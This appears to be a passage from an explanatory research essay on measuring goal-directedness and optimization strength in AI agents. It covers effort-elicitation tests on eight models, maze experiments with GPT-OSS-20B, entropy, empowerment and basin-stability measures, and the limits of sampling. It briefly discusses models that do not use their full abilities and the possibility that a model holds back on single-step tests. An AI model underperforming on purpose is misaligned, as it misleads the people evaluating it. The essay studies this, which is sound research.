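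Most of the eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic tested in March and April 2025 did not make full use of their abilities. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest. A common failure was to take too few measurements when the models had to estimate heights as part of a larger task. Prompts urging the models to try harder helped only somewhat. These models are now well behind the best, so the method is of more lasting interest than the scores.

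The ratio doesn't measure optimization strength, because a weak model and a strong one both score 100% if they do their best. It also requires a known goal and a task that splits into steps. If a model holds back when tested on a single step, Everitt and colleagues would underestimate its abilities and overestimate its goal-directedness. Still, the approach seems sound for detecting a lack of effort in ordinary tasks.

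Measurement is harder when the goal is unknown. In *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*, Xu and Rivera (2024) noted that the most rigorous definitions are hard to compute in real-world settings. They proposed checking instead whether a policy is close to optimal for many simple reward functions, and tested this in small artificial environments. Maximum entropy goal-directedness is also hard to compute in realistic settings. A computer can work out how a soft maximizer would act for each candidate goal in a game on a small grid, but doing so in an office with email and a web browser would require a planner at least as good as the agent.

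Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, returned to grids for this reason. Their agent, the open model GPT-OSS-20B, received each maze as text and had to reach a goal square one move at a time. They ran it ten times in each of 300 mazes of different sizes and densities, and compared its moves with the best possible moves. On larger and denser grids, the agent's moves were less accurate and had higher entropy.

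That entropy is hard to measure in any model that reasons before acting. Once the model has written out its reasoning, it gives its next move a probability close to 1. The uncertainty lies in which reasoning it will write. Arghal and colleagues therefore counted how often the agent made each move in repeated runs. This needs many samples. If an agent chose among four moves with equal probability, the entropy estimate from ten visits to a square would average about 1.8 bits, rather than the true 2.

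They also changed the mazes in ways that should not matter. Rotating or reflecting a maze, or swapping the start and the goal, made no significant difference, but adding an object that looked like a goal did. When a key opened a door on the way, the agent collected it and succeeded every time. When there was no door, it still picked up the key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its mistaken moves went towards the key. An observer who inferred the agent's goal from these moves might conclude that it partly wanted the key. The tests can't show whether it did, or whether it went for the key because keys in mazes are usually worth collecting in the text it learned from.

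Arghal and colleagues trained small networks to read the agent's internal activity. They recovered a rough map of the agent's position and the goal's, and the agent's moves broadly matched this map. This helps because behavioural measures can underrate an agent whose map is wrong. Such an agent may be strongly goal-directed even though it walks straight to the wrong square and so steers poorly towards the real goal.

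### What the other measures would need

Calculating empowerment requires a list of the agent's possible actions, which includes every message it could write. A 100-token message from a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens can carry up to 1,661 bits. If the final state includes a saved copy of the message, empowerment is at least 1,661 bits, even if nobody reads the message. The tester therefore has to choose which parts of the final state count, such as the contents of a database or whether a program works.

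Estimating exercised influence from recorded runs is also error-prone. Suppose an agent makes 1,000 runs, and no two have the same actions or the same final state. Calculating mutual information directly from the observed frequencies gives log₂ 1,000, or about 10 bits, even if the actions had no effect. Grouping similar states reduces the problem but again requires deciding which differences matter.

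A more practical test would be to give the agent one of 16 instructions at random and ask an observer to identify the instruction from the final state. If the observer is right 90% of the time, with errors spread evenly over the other 15, each guess carries 3.1 bits of information about the instruction. This measures how much the final state reveals about the agent's goal rather than the agent's full empowerment. The test doesn't require ranking the final states, but someone has to write the instructions.

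The remaining measures need other inputs.

| Measure | What a test on an agent needs | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Entropy reduction | Many runs from varied starting states | Deleting every file also lowers entropy |
| Do-divergence | Replays of actions recorded in other runs | Most commands fail in the wrong setting |
| Cancelling small disturbances | Tiny changes to a continuous variable | Text has no arbitrarily small changes |
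| Basin stability | Restarts and a distribution of disturbances | The score covers only those disturbances |
| Ratio of basin to target | The sizes of both sets of configurations | Nobody can count them for an open system |
| Kosoy's measure | The simplest policy that does as well | Nobody has an efficient way to find it |

The delete command acts like the reset key in the guessing game, so we can't use the Touchette–Lloyd theorem to show that a careful agent used information about the files it found. Do-divergence avoids this problem. But if the replayed actions nearly always fail in other settings, the score mainly shows that the agent used the right file names.

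Activations inside the network are continuous, so they can be disturbed by tiny amounts. Bostock derived versions of the optimization and impact measures for activations but had not tested them there. These versions might show which parts of a network cancel changes in other parts. Linking this to effects outside the network would still require a model of how the world responds to the text it produces.

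Basin stability seems the easiest to adapt. A tester can save the state of a simulated computer, delete a file or change an instruction halfway through a task, and count how often the agent still finishes. Removing one tool or component at a time would show what the agent depends on. Both tests require a criterion for whether the agent has finished, and that criterion is a preference ordering with two ranks.

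### Outcomes that nobody can sample

All of these tests become harder as tasks grow longer and less contained. The maze experiment used 3,000 runs, which would take about eight years one after another if each lasted a day. Simulated offices can be copied and run in parallel to save time, but the real world can't, and an agent that sends an email or buys something changes the conditions for the next run. Websites and other agents also change between runs, so a difference in outcomes may have nothing to do with the agent.

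Strong optimization makes the problem worse. To estimate a default probability of one in a million, we need several million runs without the agent, and each additional 10 bits requires about 1,000 times as many. If none of the default runs succeeds, as with the room-tidying robot, we get only a lower limit on the score. From a million such runs, we can conclude that the score is at least 18 bits, but we can't tell whether it is 20 or 200.

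KL on text avoids this difficulty because the models calculate the probability of even the most unlikely text, so a tester can measure a difference of 200 bits from a few responses. No such probabilities exist for the state of a company a month after an agent started work there. A simulation could supply them, but the score would then depend on how well the simulation predicts events that hardly ever happen by default.
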